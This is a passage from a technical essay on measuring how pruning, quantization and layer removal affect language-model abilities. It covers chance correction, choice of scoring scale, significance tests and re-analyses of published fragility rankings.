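For bare answers, 1/k is probably the better of the two fixed floors. At intermediate damage, only 0.2% of the errors in that format broke the template, so most damaged models were still answering in roughly the right form. When answers were written twice, most failures did break the template. Subtracting 1/k there corrects for lucky guesses that the model mostly didn't make, which may explain part of the eightfold fragility.

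### Following single questions through pruning

Wen and colleagues tested whether a damaged model can still choose the right answer to questions it can no longer answer in writing. You can't tell this from average scores, so they compared the two formats question by question. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a reading test in which each question comes with a passage. They kept those that the intact Qwen3-8B answered correctly both in writing and by option likelihood, with one right option and three wrong ones. Then they removed half the weights with Wanda and asked the questions again in both formats.

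Many of these questions became multiple-choice-only, meaning the pruned model picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Across languages, it was 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. On a second dataset, XQuAD, it was 31.9% for Qwen3-8B.

Some loss is inevitable in a design like this, because answers that were right beforehand can only stay right or become wrong. In English, overall written accuracy fell by just 1.1 points, so newly right answers probably offset most of the losses. The English share of 12% is therefore a rough guide to how many answers change when there is little net damage. The Swahili share is much higher, and written accuracy in Swahili fell by 21.3 points.

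Wen and colleagues also tested a third format, in which the prompt listed the four candidate answers and the model had to write its answer. The average normalized drop was 0.10, compared with 0.21 for open answers and 0.05 for multiple choice. The list helped only if it contained the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 75.8% with the full list, 42.2% with only the three wrong options and 32.1% with four unrelated ones.

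The paper doesn't fully define this normalization, which could mean dividing the drop by the baseline or by the baseline minus chance. The average multiple-choice score fell from 90.0% to 86.8% after pruning, which gives 0.036 by the first method and 0.049 by the second. The reported drop is 0.05, so the paper probably did subtract chance. If it didn't, subtracting chance would raise the multiple-choice drop to about 0.07, still only a third of the drop for open answers.

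The definition matters more for the middle format. As reported, putting the answer in the prompt removes about two thirds of the gap between open answers and multiple choice, even though the model still has to write the answer. That would suggest that the pruned model has more trouble finding the answer than writing it. But if the 0.10 is not corrected for guessing, correcting it for a 25% floor would raise it to about 0.15, and the two steps would be similar in size.

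### How much of this could be guessing

A model that has completely lost an item still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and Wen and colleagues' count would include that item as recognized. Let F be the share of the selected questions that the pruned model fails in writing, M the multiple-choice-only share, and R the share that it fails in writing but truly recognizes. It guesses on the remaining F − R, so

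M = R + (F − R)/4, which gives R = (M − F/4) / 0.75.

Each failure in writing is either multiple-choice-only or lost in both formats. If L is the share lost in both, F = M + L, and the formula reduces to

R = M − L/3.

In Wen and colleagues' breakdown, few questions were lost in both formats after pruning, so the correction is small. The table applies it with L at 5% and 10%. The last column shows the extreme case in which the pruned model couldn't write any of the answers.

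| Language | Multiple-choice-only | Truly recognized if L is 5% | Truly recognized if L is 10% | Truly recognized if every written answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 10% | 9% | None |
| Russian | 34% | 32% | 31% | 12% |
| Arabic | 35% | 33% | 32% | 13% |
| Swahili | 39% | 37% | 36% | 19% |
| Bengali | 50% | 48% | 47% | 33% |

Blind guessing therefore can't explain the results in the four languages with large losses, whatever L is. It could explain the English share only if 36% of the questions were lost in both formats. Nearly half of the written answers would then have failed, which is hard to reconcile with an overall drop of 1.1 points.

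But a model that has lost an item may do better than one in four. If its success rate is g, the formula becomes

R = (M − gF) / (1 − g).

With L at 5%, the pruned model failed to write 44% of the Swahili answers but chose correctly on 89% of those (39 of the 44 percentage points). If recognition played no part, g would have to be 89% to explain the whole effect.

Shortcuts can raise g considerably. A post on the forum LessWrong, *new paper it is time to move on from mcqs for llm*, reports that models can get high scores on popular benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and found that models that reason before they choose were especially good at using the options.

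Wen and colleagues' test has a weakness of this kind because the wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, and the passage stayed in the prompt. A model could often answer correctly just by picking the option that appeared in the passage.

Their control for easy options doesn't fully deal with this. They replaced the wrong options with the three other answers spelled most like the right one. With these options, pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, a chance-corrected retention of 0.95, the same as with the ordinary options. The average multiple-choice-only share changed little, from 27.2% to 26.5%. This rules out the explanation that the wrong options looked too different from the right one, but the new options would still usually be missing from the passage. Wrong options taken from the same passage would be a stronger control. An evaluator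 could also measure g directly by keeping the passage and options but replacing the question with an unrelated one.

Other evidence does suggest that the pruned model was still close to producing many of the lost answers. For questions that became multiple-choice-only, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the pruned model's possible next tokens, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. Wen and colleagues also drew ten random answers to each question and checked whether any was right. By that measure, accuracy was 57.0% before pruning and 56.3% after, while the accuracy of the model's single most probable answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Ten attempts give any model more chances to be right, but they produced a right answer for 31.4% of the pruned model's failures, compared with only 19.5% of the intact model's.

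Including one worked example in the prompt also cut the accuracy lost to pruning, from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Some of the loss may therefore have come from the language or wording of the answers. The instructions were in English for every language, and the marking program searched the output for the reference wording, so a correct answer that was in English or phrased differently could count as wrong. An example in the right language would reduce this problem.

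Bengali doesn't fit the same explanation. It had the largest multiple-choice-only share, yet with ten attempts the pruned model correctly answered only 12% of the written questions it had failed, compared with 59% in Swahili. The worked example reduced the loss only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. The pruned model could pick out Bengali answers that it seldom produced. This might be real recognition, but matching options to the passage would give the same result.

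### Models in which the order reverses

When Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, written accuracy clearly fell more than multiple-choice accuracy only in the 8- and 14-billion-weight models. In the smaller models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy. The researchers hypothesize that smaller models store answers less redundantly, so pruning also removes what the models need to recognize the right answer.

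Removing half the weights probably harms a small model more, but that alone wouldn't reverse which format loses more. If writing an answer is 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one, heavy damage brings retention in both formats close to zero, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. The selection of questions could contribute, because the comparison across sizes used all the questions, not only those the intact model got right in both formats. A small model can write few correct answers even before damage, and those are probably the ones most resistant to it, while its multiple-choice score includes many that are more easily lost. Following the same questions in both formats, as Wen and colleagues did for the larger models, would test this.

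Size alone is not the deciding factor. Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and had a larger multiple-choice-only share. In Wang and Bagci's experiment, giving a bare answer was more fragile than choosing one even in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, when only the content was counted. Wang and Bagci compare the pattern with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects. Patients lose the ability to name a thing before the ability to match its name to a picture. The similar order of loss doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms are alike.

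After the corrections, many models, though not all, still lose the ability to produce an answer before the ability to recognize it. The difference is modest for short answers without a template, and its size in the passage-based tests remains uncertain because nobody has measured how often the options give the answer away. Because there are exceptions like the small Qwen models, an evaluator can't just divide written losses by 1.5 to compare them with multiple-choice losses. It is safer to compare facts with arithmetic by testing both with multiple-choice questions and both with written ones. If arithmetic loses more in each format, the format can't be the reason.

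## Choosing a scale and testing whether two losses differ

Before claiming that arithmetic loses more than factual recall, an evaluator has to choose a unit of loss. Percentage points, retention and log-odds are all reasonable, but they can rank the same two losses differently. The evaluator also has to show that the gap between the losses is too large to be luck.

### The same two losses on four scales

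Suppose test A offers four options per question and test B asks for a written answer that nobody could guess. Damage lowers a model's score from 90% to 70% on A and from 60% to 42% on B.

| Scale | Test A | Test B | Which test loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 18 | A, slightly |
| Raw retention | 0.78 | 0.70 | B |
| Chance-corrected retention | 0.69 | 0.70 | Neither |
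| Logits lost, after correction for guessing | 1.47 | 0.73 | A, by a factor of two |

The logit, or log-odds, of a score p that has been corrected for guessing is ln(p/(1 − p)). The model's corrected score on A falls from 86.7% to 60% after the damage, so A's logit falls from 1.87 to 0.41. B's falls from 0.41 to −0.32.

Each scale depends on an assumption about what equal damage looks like. Percentage points count every lost answer equally. They suit someone for whom each extra wrong answer does the same harm, as long as the questions are presented the same way in the test as in the product. If the product also offers four options, a lucky guess is worth as much to the user as knowledge. Points are less useful for describing the model, because a score that starts at 30% can't fall by 40 points, however severe the damage to that ability.

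Using raw retention means assuming that equal damage removes the same share of the score. This makes sense for B but not for A, where random guessing still scores 25%.

Chance-corrected retention applies the same assumption only to the part of the score above chance. It fits damage that deletes known answers at random. If each known answer has a 30% chance of being lost, retention is 0.70 whatever the baseline, and A and B are damaged almost equally.

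The logit scale suits damage that weakens every answer by a similar amount, so that the answers the model barely knew fail first. It has a very similar shape to the probit scale, which recovers the equal losses in the earlier invented tests with normally distributed margins. On the logit scale, damage that takes A from 86.7% to 60% should take B from 60% to 26%. B fell only to 42%, so it looks more resistant to the damage than A.

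The evidence on answer margins favours gradual weakening over random deletion, which is a reason to consider using the logit scale. But a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70 logits and a rise from 50% to 51% as only 0.04, so a few faulty questions near the ceiling can decide the result. The logit is also undefined when a damaged model scores at or below the floor.

The choice of scale doesn't affect which test lost more when the test with the higher corrected baseline also has the lower corrected retention. That test has lost more in corrected points, in retention and in logits. In the pruned Llama model that Shrestha and colleagues retrained on the Alpaca answers, GSM8K started higher than HellaSwag (79% against 46% after the correction) and retained less (0.32 against 0.50), so it lost more on all three scales. The scales can give different results when the test with the lower baseline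 also has the lower retention, which happens if damage shrinks all margins equally.

It is sensible to choose the main scale before seeing the damaged models' scores, and to report both corrected retention and logits. If the two scales rank the losses differently, the scores alone don't show which ability is more fragile.

### Differences that a change of scale removes

Statisticians call such unequal losses interactions, and many interactions exist on one scale and vanish on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal when measured in speed but not in time, and neither scale is wrong.

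*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) shows that in memory experiments, a larger drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean faster forgetting. In an invented example, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the quality of a memory to the probability of a correct answer. All four rise steadily, so a better memory always means a better score. Under two of the curves, people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under another, they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the last, they forget more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

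These curves are monotone, which means that they never reverse the order of their inputs. An interaction is removable if some monotone change of scale makes it disappear. A researcher who knows only that the curve is monotone can rely only on crossovers, where the order of two conditions flips depending on the other variable. If the researcher also knows that the score rises more and more slowly as ability grows, as it does near a ceiling, then a gap that widens towards high scores must also widen in the underlying ability, though a gap that narrows might not narrow there. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, with both a floor and a ceiling, doesn't allow this inference.

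A two-by-two table of scores shows a crossover only if the interaction is larger than the average effect of damage or the average gap between the tests. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) warn more generally in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. For tests A and B, the average loss is 19 points, the average gap between the tests is 29 points, and the interaction is 1 point (half the difference between the two losses).

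Benchmarks are harder to compare than Loftus's conditions because each benchmark has its own curve relating ability to score. In the pruned Llama model, MMLU fell from 68.0% to 24.2% and HellaSwag from 59.2% to 42.0%, so MMLU started higher and ended lower. This crossover would be reliable evidence that MMLU lost more if both benchmarks had the same curve, but their questions differ in difficulty, and the software scores MMLU by answer letter and HellaSwag by answer text.

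Psychologists have mostly ignored Loftus's warning. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks, and none mentioned it. They also showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognized that the interaction in them was removable. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, of which four were clearly nonremovable. No article in the volume cited Loftus.

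Wagenmakers and colleagues classed 42 of the 66 as borderline, because one variable seemed to have no effect in one condition. Many claims about compressed models have this form, for example that recall stays level while reasoning collapses. Such a claim needs positive evidence that the level score really is level, which a test at its ceiling or floor can't provide.

Someone who cares only about the observed scores can fairly set aside the question of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues agree that it is useful to know that older people recall fewer words after a week, and they object only when a researcher turns a difference in scores into a claim about the underlying process. A deployer can therefore report a larger loss in points on the product's own test without settling the question of scale, but a researcher needs to settle it before calling an ability fragile.

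Two tests of the same ability can show different losses. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall how they came to suspect this in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, and researchers looked for the tasks where patients did worst. But a general deficit produces the largest gap on the tests with the highest reliability and the most variance, which tend to have questions of medium difficulty. Chapman and Chapman found that a surprisingly large number of published results were artefacts of this kind.

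Chance-corrected retention cancels the effect of faulty answer keys but not the effect of a difference in difficulty. To address difficulty, Chapman and Chapman recommend choosing tests that match in reliability, spread of scores and spread of question difficulties, judged only on healthy people. For language models, this means matching the two tests on intact models before anyone sees a damaged model's score. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* uses simulation to examine one of the measures the Chapmans proposed for such matching, so matching the full distribution of difficulty is safer than matching a single summary number.

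### Results that no change of scale can remove

Suppose pruning leaves scores of 80% on test A and 40% on test B, while quantization leaves 60% on A and 55% on B. If scores never rise as damage gets more severe, the two methods can't differ only in the overall severity of their damage, because quantization would have to be more severe to explain the scores on A and less severe to explain those on B. Stretching or squeezing either score scale doesn't change this, because the argument uses only which score is higher on each test.

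Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, call this pattern a reversed association and define it as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. According to Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, both tasks must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Here the intact model, at 90% and 60%, beats the pruned model on both tests, and the pruned and quantized models differ in opposite directions on the two tests. If more of the underlying process can only raise both scores, the opposite changes alone rule out a single process.

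An ordinary double dissociation can be much weaker evidence, because losing different amounts of a single resource can produce what looks like one. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two patients who differ only in how much they have lost of one resource, such as attention. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on another follows an S-shaped curve, staying high at first and then dropping steeply. The patient who has lost 25% of the resource does better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, and the patient who has lost 70% does worse on it.

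Comparing two tasks within each patient is misleading here because the result depends on the scale of each task. Testing for a reversed association means comparing the patients on each task separately. In this example, the patient with the larger loss does worse on both tasks, so there is no reversal.

A reversed association shows that more than one thing changed in the models, but not which things. If quantization made the model break the template that A requires, the two things might be knowledge and formatting. Kadlec and van Rooij also correct a claim by Dunn and Kirsner that the processes must be independent. In their counterexample, performance on a task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, but p₂ always equals −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, even though p₁ completely determines p₂. Something similar could happen if damage reduced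 a model's knowledge but also shortened its answers, and a strict marking program accepted short answers more often.

The argument also fails if light damage can raise a score, as when pruning with Wanda improved a Gemma model's GSM8K score by 4.8 points. Invalid answers and biases toward certain answers can also reorder scores near the floor, so it is better to look for reversals well above the floor.

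The four scores are estimates, so the evaluator has to check whether the difference on each test could be due to chance. With 300 questions per test, the 20-point difference on A is about 5.5 standard errors and the 15-point difference on B about 3.7, even if we ignore that the models answered the same questions. With 50 questions per test, the differences are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors, so the reversal might be due to chance. Searching for reversals makes false ones likely, because there are many places to look. Sixteen tasks and seven kinds of damage give 2,520 combinations of two tasks and two kinds of damage, before counting doses. Anyone who finds a reversal by searching should confirm it on new questions and new damaged copies.

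### Testing one loss, then the difference

An evaluator usually gives the intact and damaged models the same questions, so their scores are not independent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two models get different marks. Let b be the number of questions that only the intact model gets right and c the number that only the damaged model gets right. If the damage did no harm overall, each changed mark is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

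In one of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues quantized, the mildest quantizer turned 68 right decisions wrong and 39 wrong ones right. The chance of getting at least 68 heads in 107 fair coin tosses is about 0.3% (p ≈ 0.003), so the loss is probably real. Another model had 60 new errors and 59 corrections, which gives a p-value of 0.5.

The standard error of the drop in accuracy also depends on the changed marks. If a share f of the N marks change and accuracy drops by δ, it is

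√((f − δ²)/N).

Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for a baseline of 50% and a flip rate of 10%, treating the two scores as independent makes the error about 2.2 times too large, which can hide a real loss.

They tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B with six benchmarks and 25,282 questions. Rerunning the intact model, on the same or different hardware or software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the marks, and none of these reruns showed a significant loss. Using 8 bits for the attention computation and its stored values caused a small but significant loss of 0.79 points in accuracy (p about 0.00002). Another 8-bit version changed almost as many marks (8.7% against 9.0%), but its losses and gains balanced out (p = 0.60).

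Statistical significance doesn't show why a score fell. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the software that ran the copy, because a spot check with other software found a much smaller drop.

Kübler and colleagues offer three tests for comparing models across several benchmarks. One pools all the questions, one uses the benchmark with the most significant drop, and one combines the separate p-values by Fisher's method. The results can differ. A version of the 8-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points overall, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. The largest-drop test gave 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013, as one would expect if the harm was concentrated in part of the suite. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%.

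All three tests check whether the model got worse somewhere, not whether two abilities got worse by different amounts. Comparing the separate results for each ability doesn't show that either. Suppose ability A loses 5 points and ability B loses 3, each with a standard error of 2. A's loss is significant and B's is not, but the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.8, so it is not significant.

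Neuropsychologists have often diagnosed a dissociation when a patient scores abnormally on one task and normally on another. In simulations, patients with equal deficits on two tasks met this criterion very often. Error rates became acceptable when the criterion also required the difference between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the differences in healthy people. Evaluators of damaged models should likewise put an error bar on the difference between two losses.

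### Error bars on retention

Retention is a ratio of two uncertain scores, and its error depends on both. Write s for the baseline, d for the damaged score and r for the chance-corrected retention. If V_s and V_d are the sampling variances of the two scores and C is their covariance, the standard error of r is approximately

√(V_d + r²V_s − 2rC) / (s − chance).

Both models tend to do well on the same questions, so the covariance is usually positive, which makes the error smaller. The formula treats the chance level as known.

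Suppose tests A and B each have 300 questions. On A, damage turns 66 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. On B, it turns 69 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. These changes produce exactly the scores in the example. The table gives the difference between the two tests (A minus B) on each scale.

| Scale | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 2.0 | 3.9 |
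| Raw retention | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Chance-corrected retention | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Logits lost | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The difference is more than three standard errors on the logit scale and well within chance variation on the other three. A significance test therefore can't replace the choice of scale, and someone who tries all four scales and reports only the significant one will mislead readers. Tests of this size also give large standard errors. An evaluator would need roughly 770 questions per test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 in corrected retention.

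A bootstrap is often easier than the formula. The evaluator draws 300 questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's intact and damaged marks together, and recalculates retention. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap handles the lopsided errors near the floor better than the formula does. If the floor is an average over wrecked models, the evaluator should resample those models too. When A and B contain the same questions in two formats, the evaluator should keep each question's four marks together.

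Luck affects scores through the random seed as well as the choice of questions. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, two seeds at the same dose of random damage typically gave scores about 12 points apart on the same task in the same format. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points for a single run, and more questions would do little to reduce it. Some seeds do more damage to every task, so the evaluator should calculate the difference between A and B within each seed and then see how much that difference varies across seeds. Wanda and GPTQ give the same result every time for a fixed sample of calibration text, so for them the evaluator can vary the sample instead.

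### Why no significant drop is not proof of no drop

A small test can easily miss a real loss. With N questions, a flip rate f and a true loss δ, the chance that the one-sided test detects the loss at the 5% level is about

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f)).

With 300 questions and a flip rate of 9%, a test has only a 31% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. With the 25,282 questions that Kübler and colleagues used, the test would be practically certain to detect the same loss. An evaluator who tests recall on a large benchmark and reasoning on a small one could therefore find a significant loss only in recall, even if reasoning declined more.

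An evaluator who wants to argue that compression did no meaningful harm should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the data rule out a loss of that size. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.02 points on a mixture of benchmarks, with a standard error of 0.17, so its true loss on that mixture is unlikely to exceed about 0.3 points. A larger loss on the smaller benchmarks in the mixture could still have gone unnoticed.

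Kübler and colleagues point out that questions on which both models get the same mark take computation to run but add no evidence of a loss. They ran the intact model ten times on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro with some randomness and dropped the questions whose marks never changed. This nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% of the changed marks for a 4-bit version and 89% for an 8-bit one. Trimming works well for detecting damage with less computation, but it makes comparisons between two abilities unreliable because it increases the loss in points by an amount that depends on how many stable questions each test had.

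### Comparing whole dose curves

A single dose gives one loss per test, which reveals little about the right scale. Several doses show whether one test loses more throughout. Wang and Bagci fitted the exponential curve introduced with answer margins,

retention = exp(−n × h(d)),

with a strength h(d) for each dose and a fragility n for each task and format. Taking the negative logarithm of every retention should turn the results into a multiplication table, in which each entry is a fragility times a strength. Statisticians call such a table rank-one.

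If B is twice as fragile as A, its retention is always the square of A's. When A retains 0.80, B retains 0.64, and when A retains 0.50, B retains 0.25. A single number then describes the difference between the two tasks at every dose. But the model uses chance-corrected retention as its scale, so the tests in the four-scale example would come out as almost equally fragile.

To fit the table, Wang and Bagci guess the strengths, find the fragilities that fit them best, then adjust the strengths to those fragilities and repeat. They use only retentions between 0.03 and 0.97. The loss is too small to measure well when retention is close to 1, and a retention of zero or less has no logarithm. Small errors also change the logarithm a lot when retention is close to 0. An error of 0.02 either way changes the negative logarithm by about 0.04 when retention is 0.50, but by 0.3 to 0.5 when it is 0.05.

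The window could distort the results by leaving out tasks that jump from nearly intact to ruined between two doses. Wang and Bagci therefore repeated the analysis with windows of 0.05–0.95 and 0.10–0.90 and got much the same agreement between kinds of damage. The model explained 87% to 95% of the variation for noise, zeroed weights and silenced neurons, 74% to 88% for random layer removal and 70% to 93% for compression.

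These fragilities, corrected for format, give the order in which tasks fail. The order is similar under two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 when results are averaged over seeds but only 0.779 with a single seed. The order under compression correlated at 0.875 with the order under random damage to the same model. Excluding the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one lowered this correlation to 0.727, still far above 0.184, which correlations computed with shuffled task labels rarely exceeded.

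The shared order is weaker evidence about abilities than about damage, because every kind of damage was tested on the same questions. The difficulty and ceilings of those questions would also produce the same order each time.

GPTQ is an exception. Within each model, the order of losses under GPTQ correlated with the order under random damage at 0.53 to 0.90, but the GPTQ orders in different models had a median correlation of 0.095, compared with 0.924 for Wanda and 0.927 for SparseGPT. If GPTQ had only added independent noise to a shared order, the correlation between models should still have been roughly 0.3 to 0.8. This suggests that GPTQ really departs from the shared order, but there were only six pairs of models and at most four GPTQ settings per model. In an exploratory test, rounding to 2 bits without GPTQ's adjustments produced mostly the usual order in four of five models, so low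 precision alone probably doesn't explain the exception.

The order of fragility also changed for some tasks with longer answers. Wang and Bagci compared noise with Wanda on mathematics with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling, in four models. They had predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep their rank among all the tasks to within 25 percentile points, but only 10 did. GSM8K became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models, while instruction following stayed among the most robust tasks throughout. People most often claim selective losses for these longer tasks, so the order shared by short-answer tasks can't settle those claims.

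Dose curves also allow a check that doesn't depend on the scale. The evaluator plots each damaged model's score on A on the horizontal axis against its score on B on the vertical axis. If a single factor drives both scores, all the points lie near one rising curve, whatever the kind of damage. If pruned and quantized models follow clearly separate curves, a single factor can't explain the results. Wang and Bagci's nearest equivalent was a model that gave each task one fragility value for all seven kinds of damage. It explained 72% to 82% of the variation, compared with 84% to 91% for separate fits. A single factor therefore accounts for most of the pattern, and the gap could reflect real selectivity, noise or the greater flexibility of separate fits.

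The shared order is a more realistic expectation than equal loss for every task. Wang and Bagci estimated the strength of each compression from four calibration tasks, then used the fragilities measured under random damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for a forecast in which every task loses the same fraction. Predictions were almost as accurate with fragilities taken from other model families. The errors missed the 10-point target they had set in advance, but were about as large as the difference between two seeds. Someone who claims that a new method spares reasoning should show that reasoning scores are higher than such a forecast predicts, and only a large effect would stand out in a single score.

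Sawmya, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery-on-the-Line*, found a similar regularity in quantized models, where the accuracy a model recovers on one task is close to a linear function of the accuracy it recovers on another. The line can have any slope, so the tasks need not lose equally. A linear relation is also compatible with the exponential curve when damage is mild. If B is twice as fragile as A and A retains 0.90, the curve gives 0.81 for B and a line with a slope of 2 gives 0.80. If A retains only 0.50, the curve gives 0.25 and the line gives zero.

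A line like this helps to identify unusual models. Bates and colleagues show that when two measures are highly correlated, a patient with a rare combination of moderate scores can be more unusual than one with extreme scores on both. They recommend estimating the correlation from a large group of patients, because healthy people score too close to the ceiling for it to show. For compression, the reference group would be many damaged copies of similar models. If copies that retain 0.90 on recall usually retain about 0.80 on reasoning, a copy that retains 0.90 and 0.60 is worth examining, even if other copies have lost far more on both.

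## Re-reading published rankings of fragile abilities

Forecasts and dose curves require access to the damaged models. A reader of a published ranking usually has only a table of scores and a description of the tests, but these are often enough to see how much of the ranking depends on the scoring.

### Do the deeper layers do the reasoning?

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. For each number of layers, they deleted the block whose output was closest in direction to its input, usually one of the deeper blocks. They then healed the model by retraining it briefly on web text. MMLU scores stayed almost flat at first and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45% to 55% in the Llama-2 models. Over the same range, the healed models' loss on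 web text, a graded measure of how badly they predict the next token, rose slowly and steadily.

Llama-2-70B's GSM8K score, by contrast, fell as soon as any layers were removed, and dropped from 50.0% to 10.6% at 20% removal, according to Wang and Bagci. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing and retrieving knowledge, while the deeper layers matter for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

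The ranking survives the objection that MMLU requires a letter and GSM8K a written solution. Gromov and colleagues addressed this with two more tests, a better control than most compression studies include. Scores on MMLU with written reasoning also held up, while scores on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, declined from the start. Answer format alone therefore doesn't determine which abilities are fragile in these models.

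The written version of MMLU is a weaker control than it looks, though. The intact model scored only about 43% on it, which is 18 points above guessing and would fail Wang and Bagci's 0.4 rule if the floor is 25%. A model can also write poor reasoning and still pick the right letter, whereas one wrong step in a GSM8K solution usually makes the answer wrong. The control shows that the pruned model can still write out reasoning and reach an answer, but it doesn't rule out that errors accumulate when each step depends on the one before.

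The ranking is harder to defend against the objection about ceilings and margins. Overall difficulty can't explain it, because HellaSwag is the easier test for models like this one. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, measured 85.6% on HellaSwag and 63.2% on MMLU for the chat version of Llama-2-70B. But MMLU's plateau could still come from a mix of secure answers and guesses, and HellaSwag's options are whole sentence endings, several of which may be nearly as likely as the right one. Gromov and colleagues don't report answer margins, so margins could still explain the ranking. The most convincing evidence for their conclusion would be a reversal, in which removing shallow layers harms MMLU more than GSM8K.

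The contrast between the smooth loss and the sudden drop in MMLU is also weaker evidence than it looks. Before healing, the loss on web text jumped at roughly the same points where MMLU dropped. It became smooth only after retraining on the same kind of text, so the contrast may partly reflect what the retraining repaired. The models may also have lost the ability to answer by letter rather than the knowledge, as one of the pruned Llama models probably did. Measuring the log-probability that the healed models give the correct MMLU answers would help separate these possibilities.

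### An audit of 20 studies

Wang and Bagci checked 20 studies of models that lost abilities through compression, hardware faults, further training or longer prompts. They noted each test's format, scoring rule, chance level and dose, and recalculated the losses with chance set to zero where they had the numbers to do so. They could recompute 13 rankings. In nine of these, the gap between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed after the correction or when they compared only tests of the same format.

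One of the reversals concerns layer removal. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *ShortGPT* that written summarization collapsed in models with 7 billion weights. Wang and Bagci calculated that in the 13-billion-weight models, summarization lost 25% to 39% of its score, while the yes-or-no test BoolQ lost 55% to 61% of its score above chance.

This reversal depends heavily on the two floors. If the intact model scored 80% on BoolQ, the corrected losses would correspond to damaged scores of 62% to 64%. A model that always answers yes scores about the same, so the real loss could be almost total. The raw BoolQ score, however, would have fallen by only 21% to 23%, less than the summarization score. Summarization scores usually count words shared with a reference summary, so even a worthless summary scores above zero. If it gets a third of the intact score, the summarization losses rise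 to between 38% and 59%, and most of the reversal disappears. The published version of *ShortGPT* also reports different summarization results from the preprint that Wang and Bagci used.

For quantization to 3 bits, the gap in fragility narrows but the order stays the same. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that scores fell more on GSM8K than on MMLU. The table gives Wang and Bagci's corrected losses, and the last column converts them into relative fragility using the exponential retention curve.

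| Model size, weights | GSM8K loss | MMLU loss | Fragility of GSM8K relative to MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
| 13 billion | 34% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 70 billion | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |

Wang and Bagci found that when models are compressed, short written answers are about 1.4 times as fragile as answers chosen from a list of options. The answer format alone could therefore account for the gap in the smallest and largest models, but probably not in the middle one. The 1.4 figure comes from short answers in other models, so it is only a rough guide to GSM8K.

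Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* that mathematics degraded most. After correction, mathematics no longer degraded more than other abilities in three of five settings, but it still did in the other two. The claim is therefore too general, though it may be right for some models.

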